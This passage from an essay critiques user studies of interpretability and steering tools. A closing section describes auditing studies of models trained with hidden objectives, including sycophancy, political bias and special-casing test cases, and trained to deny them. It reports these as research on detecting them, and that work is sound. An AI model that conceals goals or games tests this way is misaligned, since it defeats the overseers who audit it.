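This matters for negative results such as the one for "climbing". *Many Are My Names* (2026) argues that removing one feature understates its role, because a model can recover the same information from other tokens, and recommends steering in both directions instead. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), suppression supported the proposed roles of 183 out of 405 features, and activation supported those of another 100. Neither method supported the proposed roles of the remaining 30 per cent. Before ruling out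 climbing, a user should strengthen those neurons on decimals that Llama compares correctly and see whether it starts making mistakes.

The user should also check unrelated tasks for side effects, as described earlier, and add tasks that might need the suppressed neurons. For the Bible neurons, the user can ask Llama which of two verses comes later. If Llama can no longer answer, the label was probably at least partly right, but the repair has also impaired a useful ability.

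Finally, the user should try a plain prompt, such as Liang's suggestion of starting the question with "In maths". If that works as well as suppressing the neurons, it is the better fix, though the neurons may still be part of the cause. With Sandoval's formats, the user can also compare the Bible neurons' activations when Llama gets 9.8 and 9.11 right and when it gets them wrong, which takes only two runs of the model. If the neurons are equally active both times, they can't by themselves explain why only one format works.

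## What non-specialists learn from these interfaces

Most users will look at the display, try an intervention or two and form an opinion without testing the explanation thoroughly. That makes it important to know what non-specialists learn from these tools. Transluce reports interviewing more than a dozen users of Monitor but no controlled study, so it has no measurement of whether they understood Llama better after using it.

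Praise from users doesn't show whether they learned something true about the model. The commenter who solved the "berry" question wrote beneath Transluce's founding letter that they had enjoyed using Monitor, and that the fix resembled the one for the question about 9.8 and 9.11. The first remark is only about the tool, while the second is a general idea about Llama. Finding out whether that idea is right would require asking the commenter to predict Llama's answers to new questions.

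Researchers have tested several related interfaces with people. The results are easy to misread because people can enjoy a display, or trust a model more after seeing it, without learning anything about the model.

### What TalkTuner's users found out

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates of its user, on 19 people who answered advertisements. They were not typical users, since sixteen were students or researchers, nine had doctoral degrees, and most had a background in science or technology. Each participant asked for advice on an outfit for a birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with a plain chatbot, one with the dashboard, and one with the dashboard and its controls.

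After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about the user's age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time. This figure measures only the probes' accuracy, since participants could have learned nothing even from a dashboard that was always right. The probes were much more accurate on generated conversations, so invented users seem to have been easier to classify than real ones. Over all turns, the dashboard was less accurate for women (58.6 per cent) than for men (70.4 per cent).

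Even when the dashboard's estimate of a user was wrong, it could help them understand why they got a strange answer. One man, who hadn't mentioned his gender, saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. Chen and colleagues observed several cases like this, in which the estimate was wrong about the person but matched how the chatbot was treating them.

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study learned most from the controls. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. One noticed that answers became much shorter when they changed the user's education or socioeconomic status. Three got more detailed answers with the gender set to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile. The researchers had not anticipated some of these biases.

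These discoveries describe how the chatbot behaves when steered, and it may treat real users differently without steering. Steering can have off-target effects, as in the false statement about direct flights. Participants also mostly compared one answer with another, and two answers can differ in length for many reasons. A user could test a discovery by turning steering off and running otherwise identical prompts that say "I'm a man" or "I'm a woman" several times each.

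Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when the dashboard was right about them. Accuracy about the user is a doubtful reason for trust, since a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them bad exercise advice. But trust often fell when participants found stereotyped answers. Participants liked the dashboard and rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7, although five found it uncomfortable to see the estimates and seven worried about privacy.

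Chen and colleagues used questionnaires and interviews but report no test of comprehension. Six participants said that the user model partly resembles how people deal with one another, and one of them found this reassuring. Asking participants what the percentages meant might have shown whether they took a probe's output to be the chatbot's opinion of them.

### Predicting a chatbot's personality

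In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) came closer to measuring understanding by asking people to make predictions. Their display forecasts a custom chatbot's traits from its system prompt, the instructions that set its character before a conversation begins.

To build it, they wrote five pairs of opposing instructions for each of eight traits, with the help of a language model. For empathy, one instruction asks for compassion and its opposite for detachment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 40 questions under each instruction. Subtracting the average activations on one side from those on the other gives a direction **b** for the trait. If **a** is the model's activation vector at the last token of the user's system prompt, then

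trait score = (**a** · **b**) / |**b**|

The software rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, using prompts written to express each trait as strongly as possible. It then draws each score as a wedge around a circle, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

Eighty people recruited online each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. They predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait, on a scale from 0 to 10. Then 42 saw the display and 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could revise the prompt.

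Each trait has two labels, such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic". The scores never indicated a toxic chatbot, so the analysis covered the other 15 labels. People's predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of them. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the display showed. Karny and colleagues conclude that users systematically misjudge how their chatbots will behave.

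That conclusion goes too far, because the researchers compared users' predictions with their own trait scores instead of with what the chatbots did in conversation. They had tested the scores on machine-written prompts that asked for a trait at one of five levels. The requested level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34 per cent for hallucination, so when a user's prediction about whether a chatbot will make things up differs from the displayed score, the user may well be right.

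Participants' ratings are also hard to compare with the display's scores. For empathy, a score of 1 means as empathetic as the most extreme test prompts, which participants never saw. A participant who rates empathy at 9 out of 10, which might become 0.8 on the display's scale, counts as too optimistic if the display shows 0.5. Still, participants had a sense of which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their predictions rose with the scores for all 15 labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

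Karny and colleagues collected trait predictions only before showing the display, so it is unknown whether the display improved them. Afterwards, they asked participants again how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups felt equally able. The display also didn't change what people did. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar traits. The researchers suggest the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts for a supportive chatbot work reasonably well.

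They also report that the display increased trust. Afterwards, people who had seen it rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (*p* = 0.042). However, the first group was already slightly more trusting before it saw the display, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.437). The result is also one of ten comparisons in its table. If the display had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one *p*-value below 0.05.

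The evidence that people liked the display is much stronger. They rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. One participant, who had asked explicitly for honesty, had good reason to like it. The display showed that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing honesty, and the chatbot then stated something false. The display is meant to give this kind of warning, but a single case can't show how often such warnings are right, especially for honesty, which the scores capture poorly.

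### Learning how text generation works

The best evidence that non-specialists gain understanding comes from Transformer Explainer, a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser and doesn't label concepts. Users type a sentence, follow its tokens through an animated diagram of the layers, and watch the next-token probabilities change as they adjust the settings.

*Transformer Explainer* (2024) reports a study in which 90 people who knew little about generative AI spent up to 45 minutes with either the tool, a blog post or a video series, then took a closed-book quiz of seven questions. Users of the tool got 73.3 per cent right, significantly more than either of the other groups. They did less well on the purpose of the MLP, the only topic for which the tool had no dedicated interactive elements. That fits the idea that interaction helps people learn, although the MLP may just be harder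 to understand.

Video viewers rated their own understanding about as highly as users of the tool did, but scored as low on the quiz as blog readers. Self-ratings alone would therefore have made the video look about as good as the tool. One viewer rated their understanding four out of five but admitted forgetting the details by the time of the quiz.

The designers excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, for reasons such as rushing the quiz or barely using the material. If one format bored people more than another, these exclusions could have left groups with different levels of motivation. The designers also tested only whether the tool was better, not worse. A two-sided test would double both *p*-values, from 0.021 to 0.042, which is still significant but less convincing.

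Lincroft and colleagues wanted non-specialists to investigate particular predictions, such as Llama's miscount of the rs in "berry", which general knowledge of how transformers work doesn't explain. They began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used a programming notebook to see which vocabulary tokens Llama-3.1-8B's internal state was closest to at each layer.

The students could make observations without much trouble, but they struggled to design experiments that would show what the observations meant. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, used a prompt that listed pairs such as "king: queen" and ended with "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to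 draw a conclusion about the model in general from this. Another student made more graphs than they could read.

Some students became less confident that they could explain how language models produce text, mainly those who had been the most confident beforehand. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction because the same students made competent observations. That is plausible, but the study didn't test the students' knowledge, so the students may instead have been confused.

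### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

The workshop led to PatchLens, a tool that lets users drag an internal state from one prompt to another. Lincroft and colleagues compared it with Transformer Explainer in a study of 61 people with no formal background in AI. Each person spent part of an hour-long session with one of the tools and then answered 13 multiple-choice questions.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
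|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 11 people | 3 people |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 3 people | 13 people |

PatchLens users answered an average of 1.22 fewer of the 13 questions correctly than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The data fit a large advantage for Transformer Explainer, no difference, or a very small advantage for PatchLens. One question used the term "weights", which PatchLens doesn't teach. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. With all 13 questions and six participants whom the researchers had excluded, it shrinks to 0.54. Transformer Explainer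 users scored higher in every version of the analysis, but they were also more interested in learning about AI at the start. Because nobody took the test beforehand, the study can't show how much either group learned.

PatchLens users and Transformer Explainer users rated their understanding about equally, although PatchLens users answered fewer questions correctly. The researchers also compared ratings with accuracy on each of nine learning objectives, converting the ratings to percentages so that 1 out of 5 became 0% and 5 became 100%. PatchLens users' ratings were higher than their accuracy on six objectives, while Transformer Explainer users' ratings were higher on only one. Someone who chose 3 out of 5 probably didn't mean "I would get half the questions right", so this comparison can't prove that anyone was overconfident. However, the researchers used the same conversion for both groups,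 and PatchLens users' ratings were higher relative to their scores.

Users of the two tools differed most in what they did. Two-thirds of PatchLens users wrote prompts from scratch, while nearly everyone who changed the text in Transformer Explainer only added to the default sentence. This is partly due to how the tools are designed. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial supplies 18 examples and repeatedly suggests that users try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place.

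Even so, many of the prompts were sensible experiments. The tutorial shows that the model doesn't remember a favourite colour from an earlier conversation. One participant adapted this by asking for their mother's name, which they claimed to have told the model the day before. Fourteen others built their own patterns of arithmetic examples. These participants had started to vary a question and see what changed, which the workshop students had struggled to do. They changed the content but kept the tutorial's form, so a tutorial's examples may largely determine what users go on to investigate.

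PatchLens users also reported less mental effort than Transformer Explainer users, but the other three ratings of the experience did not clearly differ. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark for acceptable usability. PatchLens users wrote more about difficulty operating the grid, while Transformer Explainer users wrote more about difficulty with the technical terms. A designer can fix a confusing control more easily than a difficult subject, but PatchLens users may also have had less trouble with the terms because the tool taught fewer of them.

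The quiz may not have measured what people learn best from PatchLens. Its questions are about language models in general, such as whether "99% sure" in a model's answer is a measured probability, or whether a model's account of its own reasoning is a record of its internal steps. Participants didn't have to investigate a particular prediction, so someone who had learned how to find out why "Rome" turned into "Paris" would get no extra points for it.

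### A drop in scores that may not be real

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 people an interactive article on one of four topics, a PDF version of it, or no tutorial. The interactive article on language models let readers hide a word in a sentence and see how the model's guesses for it changed as they edited the rest. Test scores on this topic fell in all three groups, but people who used the interactive article rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56).

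Together, these results suggest false confidence, although scores may have fallen only because the second test was harder. The first test was about a model that summarises scientific papers, and the second was about a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a legal brief.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than the other topics. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the problem may be how the article represented the model. But scores also fell among people who had read nothing, which a harder second test would explain and neither suggestion does. Giving half the participants the tests in reverse order would have distinguished between these explanations.

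The gains on the other topics are also weak evidence that the interactive article helped. On how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions, the average score rose by 0.14 with the interactive article (from 0.53 to 0.67, *p* < 0.001) and by 0.12 with no tutorial (from 0.46 to 0.58, *p* = 0.047). These gains are similar despite the very different *p*-values. Across all four topics, after adjusting for people's first scores, the researchers found no significant difference between the interactive article and either alternative. Much of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice.

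### Charts with a written explanation

A language model can also explain the charts to non-specialists. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that shows three analyses of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first is a heatmap of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer. The second places the prompt on a three-dimensional map of tasks, such as translation or naming capitals. The third is a graph of the features active from layer to layer. Under each chart, a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, explains it in plain language.

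ELIA also splits each explanation into separate claims and checks them against the data behind the chart. Depending on the type of chart, 87 to 100 per cent of the claims passed. This check helps guard against invented numbers, but an explanation can pass and still misrepresent how OLMo-2 reached its answer if the chart does. Qwen also wrote the feature labels and itself judged the vaguer claims, such as that early layers "handle syntax".

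Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Those new to language models got 95 per cent of the questions right, those with some experience got 98 per cent, and experts got all of them right. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and interpret this as a sign that the explanations helped beginners catch up.

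The questions were too easy to show that experience makes no difference. A score of 95 per cent on nine questions is less than half a mistake per person, which leaves experts almost no room to do better. With only 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the observed 0.30 doesn't rule out a moderate advantage for experience. Eidt and Feldhus report no comparison with the same charts without explanations. Participants also often asked the person running the session for context, so some of the help may have come from that person.

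Participants gave the map of tasks the highest possible median rating for clarity, while the heatmap got 3 out of 5 for ease of use. People may well prefer the map because it looks familiar. But it reduces thousands of dimensions to three, so two prompts that appear close together may be far apart in the model. A clarity rating wouldn't reveal this problem, but asking participants which of two prompts OLMo-2 treats as more similar to a third might.

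### Designing a decisive test

None of these studies shows whether a display like Monitor's helps people understand a model. The most direct test would be whether people who have used it can predict what the model will do next. Researchers have already used prediction to test pictures of what activates a unit in a vision model. For Monitor, participants could spend half an hour investigating a few of Llama's mistakes in counting letters and comparing decimals. They would then close the interface and predict Llama's answers to 24 new questions, choosing between two answers for each.

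The researchers need to run the questions through Llama first and pick 12 that it answers correctly and 12 that it gets wrong. Otherwise, a participant who learned only that Llama is bad at spelling could do well by always predicting a mistake. Some questions should also depend on the explanation, like the ones about "mirror" and "butter" that would test whether Llama reads "rs" as rupees.

A study should randomly assign people to three groups. The first uses Monitor for half an hour. The second chats with Llama for the same time without Monitor, because people can learn a lot about a chatbot just by asking it questions. The third uses Monitor with shuffled labels to test whether the labels matter, since people might do better with any display that makes them slow down, suppress something and compare the answers.

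It would be better to swap the names of whole clusters than to shuffle the labels of single neurons. Random labels rarely form clusters, so the AI linter would show fewer of them, and participants might notice that something was wrong. The swapped clusters should be similar in size and appear about equally often, and each swap should last the whole session. For example, the currency neurons might be called "weather" throughout, and suppressing them would change Llama's answers exactly as before. The exemplars would have to move with the names, because otherwise anyone who opened the cluster would see prices under "weather". The researchers should explain the deception afterwards.

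If people with the real labels predict better than people with the shuffled ones, they have learned something true about Llama from the labels. If the two groups do equally well and both beat the chat group, the benefit probably comes from experimenting with the neurons, and a simpler interface with no labels might work as well. The worst outcome would be that neither group predicts better than the chat group but both feel more confident in their predictions.

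To detect this, participants should state how likely each prediction is to be right, from 50 to 100 per cent. This avoids having to convert a vague rating into a percentage. A standard way to score such statements is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Always saying 50 per cent gives 0.25. Suppose a participant is right 60 per cent of the time. If they always say 60 per cent, their score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If they always say 90 per cent, it is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. The second person knows more about Llama than someone who guesses, but would be worse off acting on that knowledge with such confidence.

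The PatchLens study gives an idea of how many people such a test needs. With 61 participants, Lincroft and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 questions. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so to detect the 1.22 that they observed would take

61 × (2.20 / 1.22)² ≈ 198 people

or about 100 in each of two groups. If the true difference is only half as large, the study would need four times as many, or nearly 800. A new test with different questions would need a small pilot to see how widely scores vary.

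Comparing Monitor with both alternatives would take about 120 people in each of the three groups, or 360 in total. This is up from 100 per group because the significance threshold is halved to allow for two comparisons. At $12 per person, the rate in both the PatchLens and Transformer Explainer studies, paying them would cost roughly $4,300 before fees. The researchers should also set their exclusion rules in advance and report the results with everyone included, because six people were enough to cut the difference by more than half in the PatchLens study.

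If all 24 questions are about spelling and decimals, the study can show only that Monitor helps with those topics, even with 360 participants. A second set of questions, on a subject nobody investigated during the session, would show whether people had learned something more general about Llama.

The studies of PatchLens and Transformer Explainer tested people immediately after a single session, so it would also be worth inviting participants back a week later to use an ordinary chatbot and decide which of its answers to accept. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether lessons about language models help people make these decisions. In one study, people who had received a short lesson accepted wrong recommendations as often as before and ignored more of the correct ones. In another, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a chatbot's answers.

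## What researchers and writers do with these interfaces

People who use these tools at work have a goal, such as correcting a wrong prediction, finishing a draft or finding a hidden fault, which makes it easier to measure whether a tool helped them. Reaching the goal doesn't always show that they understood the model, because someone can correct an answer for the wrong reason.

### Debugging an image model

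Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space. Seven of them had never steered a model. In the first task, words written on a picture overrode what the picture showed. For example, CLIP gave "zebra" a probability of 72 per cent for a picture of a banana with that word written on it. In the second task, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's prediction of the person's job towards a lower-status one, such as from doctor to nurse.

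Participants worked in SemanticLens, which listed sparse autoencoder features by their attribution to the prediction, with images that strongly activate each feature. At first they had only this list. When they had begun to form hypotheses or had stopped making progress, the researchers switched on sliders, each with a setting *m* from −1 to 1:

new activation = old activation × (1 + *m*)

A "woman" feature with an activation of 3.3 falls to 0 at a slider setting of −1 and rises to 6.6 at +1. A feature at zero stays at zero, so these sliders can't add a concept that CLIP hasn't detected, although Monitor's clamp can do this with Llama.

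| | Written words | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the feature responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Some participants corrected CLIP without knowing what was wrong, so the perfect score for corrections doesn't show that they all understood its mistakes. One needed four attempts at the first task and never recognised that the words written in the picture were misleading CLIP. Another recognised the problem but didn't find the feature behind it, and instead raised features for bananas and cities until CLIP answered "banana" and "Berlin". Raising features for the right answer leaves CLIP just as likely to be misled by the words on the next picture. The participant could use this method only because the screen showed the correct label, which someone using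 CLIP on new pictures wouldn't have.

Labarta and colleagues caution that both faults were easy to spot and that the success rate may not hold for subtler ones. A harder test would apply each participant's slider settings to fifty new pictures, some with misleading words and others with useful ones, such as the name on a shop sign. The pictures with useful words would help detect a repair that stops CLIP from using text at all, because CLIP would then do worse on them.

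Once they had the sliders, all eight participants tested an idea by intervening, and six based their trust on how the model responded. One participant had already trusted the explanations highly because they fitted the prediction, and later valued being able to check them. The use of intervention is partly a result of the study's design, since nobody could intervene before the sliders appeared. Steering also always came second, when participants had spent longer with the same pictures and knew the interface better. The gender task always followed the one with written words, so practice may explain why it took fewer attempts. Giving half the participants a second round with attribution alone would have helped separate the effect of steering from that of extra time.

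Seven participants relied mainly on suppressing features. Only two tried raising a feature, and one of them also suppressed features. The researchers suspect that the interface encouraged suppression because it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer.

Only one participant understood what the sliders did. Four thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and one thought of it as fine-tuning. Changing a weight affects every picture, but a slider setting affects only the run it is applied to, so someone who confuses the two may believe they have repaired CLIP when they have corrected only one prediction. Still, three participants said that correcting single predictions doesn't guarantee a general repair, and one proposed a global score that would show how much a local fix worsens other predictions.

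### What ConceptViz's ratings leave out

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz, their feature-search tool, with 12 computer science students. All had taken part in language-model research and had some understanding of sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their own choice.

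They then rated ten statements from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for wanting to use the system again. The steering view averaged 4.58 for letting people observe a feature's causal effect.

Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose for "negative emotions" or whether the choices were good. They could have counted how many students picked the same feature, then checked whether that feature was active on new sentences about grief and anger but not on cheerful ones. They also had no comparison group using a simpler search, so the ratings can't show that ConceptViz's extra views helped the students find better features.

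The interviews are more informative. One student valued examples where a feature's activation and description disagreed, which are the most likely to expose a wrong label. Another said users sometimes need several steering attempts to get a meaningful result. This carries the same risk of overfitting as trying one Monitor cluster after another.

### Sliders for writers

Writers don't need to explain a model, only to get a better draft from it. DimSteer, the writing tool by Mallavarapu and Gu, finds its sliders separately for each request. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, writes 30 drafts, and the software averages the layer-21 activations across each one. It then finds the three directions along which these averages vary most, and another language model names each direction after comparing drafts from its two ends. Near-duplicate names are dropped, which leaves one to three sliders. As the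 model writes each token of the revised draft, the software changes its internal state **h** to

**h** + |**h**| × (α₁**v**₁ + α₂**v**₂ + α₃**v**₃)

where each **v** is a direction of length 1 and each α is a slider setting between −1.5 and 1.5. A single slider at 0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as the state itself.

Sixteen people, all regular users of AI writing tools, revised five drafts twice, once with the sliders and once by prompting the same model. Half of them used the sliders first. The ratings below are medians out of 7.

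| | Sliders | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | 5 |
| Effort | 2 | 6 |
| Frustration | 2 | 5 |
| Average time per draft | 3.2 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| Own success | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control with it | 9 people | 7 people |
| Would rather use it for own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The sliders made revision feel easier, but the study gives no evidence that they improved the writing, since nobody rated the finished drafts without knowing which method had produced them. Participants may also have finished sooner because a few sliders offer fewer choices than a text box. Those who preferred prompting liked that they could explain exactly what they wanted, and several people asked for both methods together. DimSteer normally allows this, but the researchers told participants to rely on the sliders so that they could be tested separately from prompting.

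The sliders also gave people ideas. Fifteen of the 16 said they wouldn't have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, couldn't find the word for it, and liked a slider called "Dissonance".

A chatbot might supply such ideas without any access to activations. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared DimSteer's slider names with names a commercial chatbot suggested for the same requests. They preferred DimSteer's set 21 times out of 32, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 per cent of the time. When they rated the names individually, they judged 81 per cent of DimSteer's useful and 84 per cent of the chatbot's. DimSteer's names were more often both useful and unexpected (28 of 96, against 16 of 96). The study compared only names, so it doesn't show which sliders would work better.

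Participants were close to neutral on whether a slider changed only what its name described, and 13 of them used the view that highlights changes. A wrong label does less harm in writing than in debugging, because a writer can read the new draft and judge whether it is, for example, more formal. The writer is less likely to notice if the slider has also altered a fact.

### Finding planted faults

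Auditing a model is hard because auditors don't know in advance what is wrong with it. To test auditing tools, researchers train a fault into a model and ask people or AI agents to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams of researchers investigated a model with a planted objective, and three found it. Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helped, and participants can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

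AI auditors can repeat the exercise as often as needed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, and it solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

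In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared how often an AI investigator identified a model's hidden behaviour with and without each tool. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success.

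| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |

The three best tools are prefilling, which forces an answer to begin with chosen words; user sampling, which makes the model write the user's next message; and text completion, which has the model continue plain text outside the chat format. None of them inspects the model's internals. A second model writes many prompts for each tool. Without those prompts, these three tools did no better than chat alone.

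Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or change activations. With the milder training against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on versions trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour, but left it at about 34 per cent on versions that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. With stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. How useful a tool looks can therefore depend on how researchers planted the hidden behaviour.

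### Why useful evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool reveals something relevant but doesn't help its user find the fault. In one example, a version of Llama cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed directly relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent using it still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

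The same tool worked better on a version that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features suggested asking about regulation. Asking about the right subject was probably enough to expose the bias, whereas the cheating appeared only if the agent set the right kind of problem. On the regulation bias, activation oracles led to 14 successes and prefilling with generated prompts led to 15.

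Steering towards honesty did the most harm. The steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Steering can have off-target effects on confessions, as on any other text, so an auditor needs to confirm them in the unsteered model. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

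In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, natural language autoencoders helped the agent when it had no access to training data, but gave no benefit when it could search just the pretraining data. This data contained a fictional paper describing the planted biases. A keyword search found the paper almost immediately, and the autoencoder was nearly a distraction. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual quirks but not the motive that connected them. Bazzani and Mossing have since found that, on some auditing tasks, natural language autoencoders can improve early in training and then get worse as training continues.

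Planted faults may also be unusually easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model trained to keep a secret word can have activations related to that word even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake, such as Gemma's misreading of a function, is often in the prompt, so a tool that reports it adds little to what the user could read there.

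In a study by Karvonen and colleagues, activation-reading tools didn't improve an agent's predictions about ordinary model behaviour. The tools' outputs sometimes led the agent to the right answer and sometimes misled it. The agent couldn't steer the model, so the result applies only to reading activations. For many everyday mistakes, editing the prompt and rerunning the model is a more direct test. An AI agent can do a full investigation of this kind for about one or two dollars.

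### How specialists differ from other users

Non-specialists are often willing to experiment. In the study by Lincroft and colleagues, PatchLens users entered 211 different prompts. But non-specialists need help choosing a comparison and interpreting the result. Specialists need evidence that a finding holds beyond the example on the screen, so their interface should let them run a saved intervention on a whole test set. Writers need to see changes quickly and be able to undo them.

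Both specialists and non-specialists can mistake a corrected answer for proof of their explanation. A SemanticLens participant called it "a proof for the hypothesis" when removing text-related features corrected one prediction. The "berry" commenter had about as much evidence for the rupee explanation.

Seeing a machine's inner workings can make a wrong explanation of it more convincing. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that supposedly played chess. Its presenter showed audiences the gears inside while a human chess master hid behind them.

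Specialists avoid some of these mistakes. Five of the eight SemanticLens participants mentioned limits to their causal claims without being asked, and one wanted results on a full test set before trusting the method. But the tasks ended once the predictions were right, so none had to show that a repair worked on a new image.
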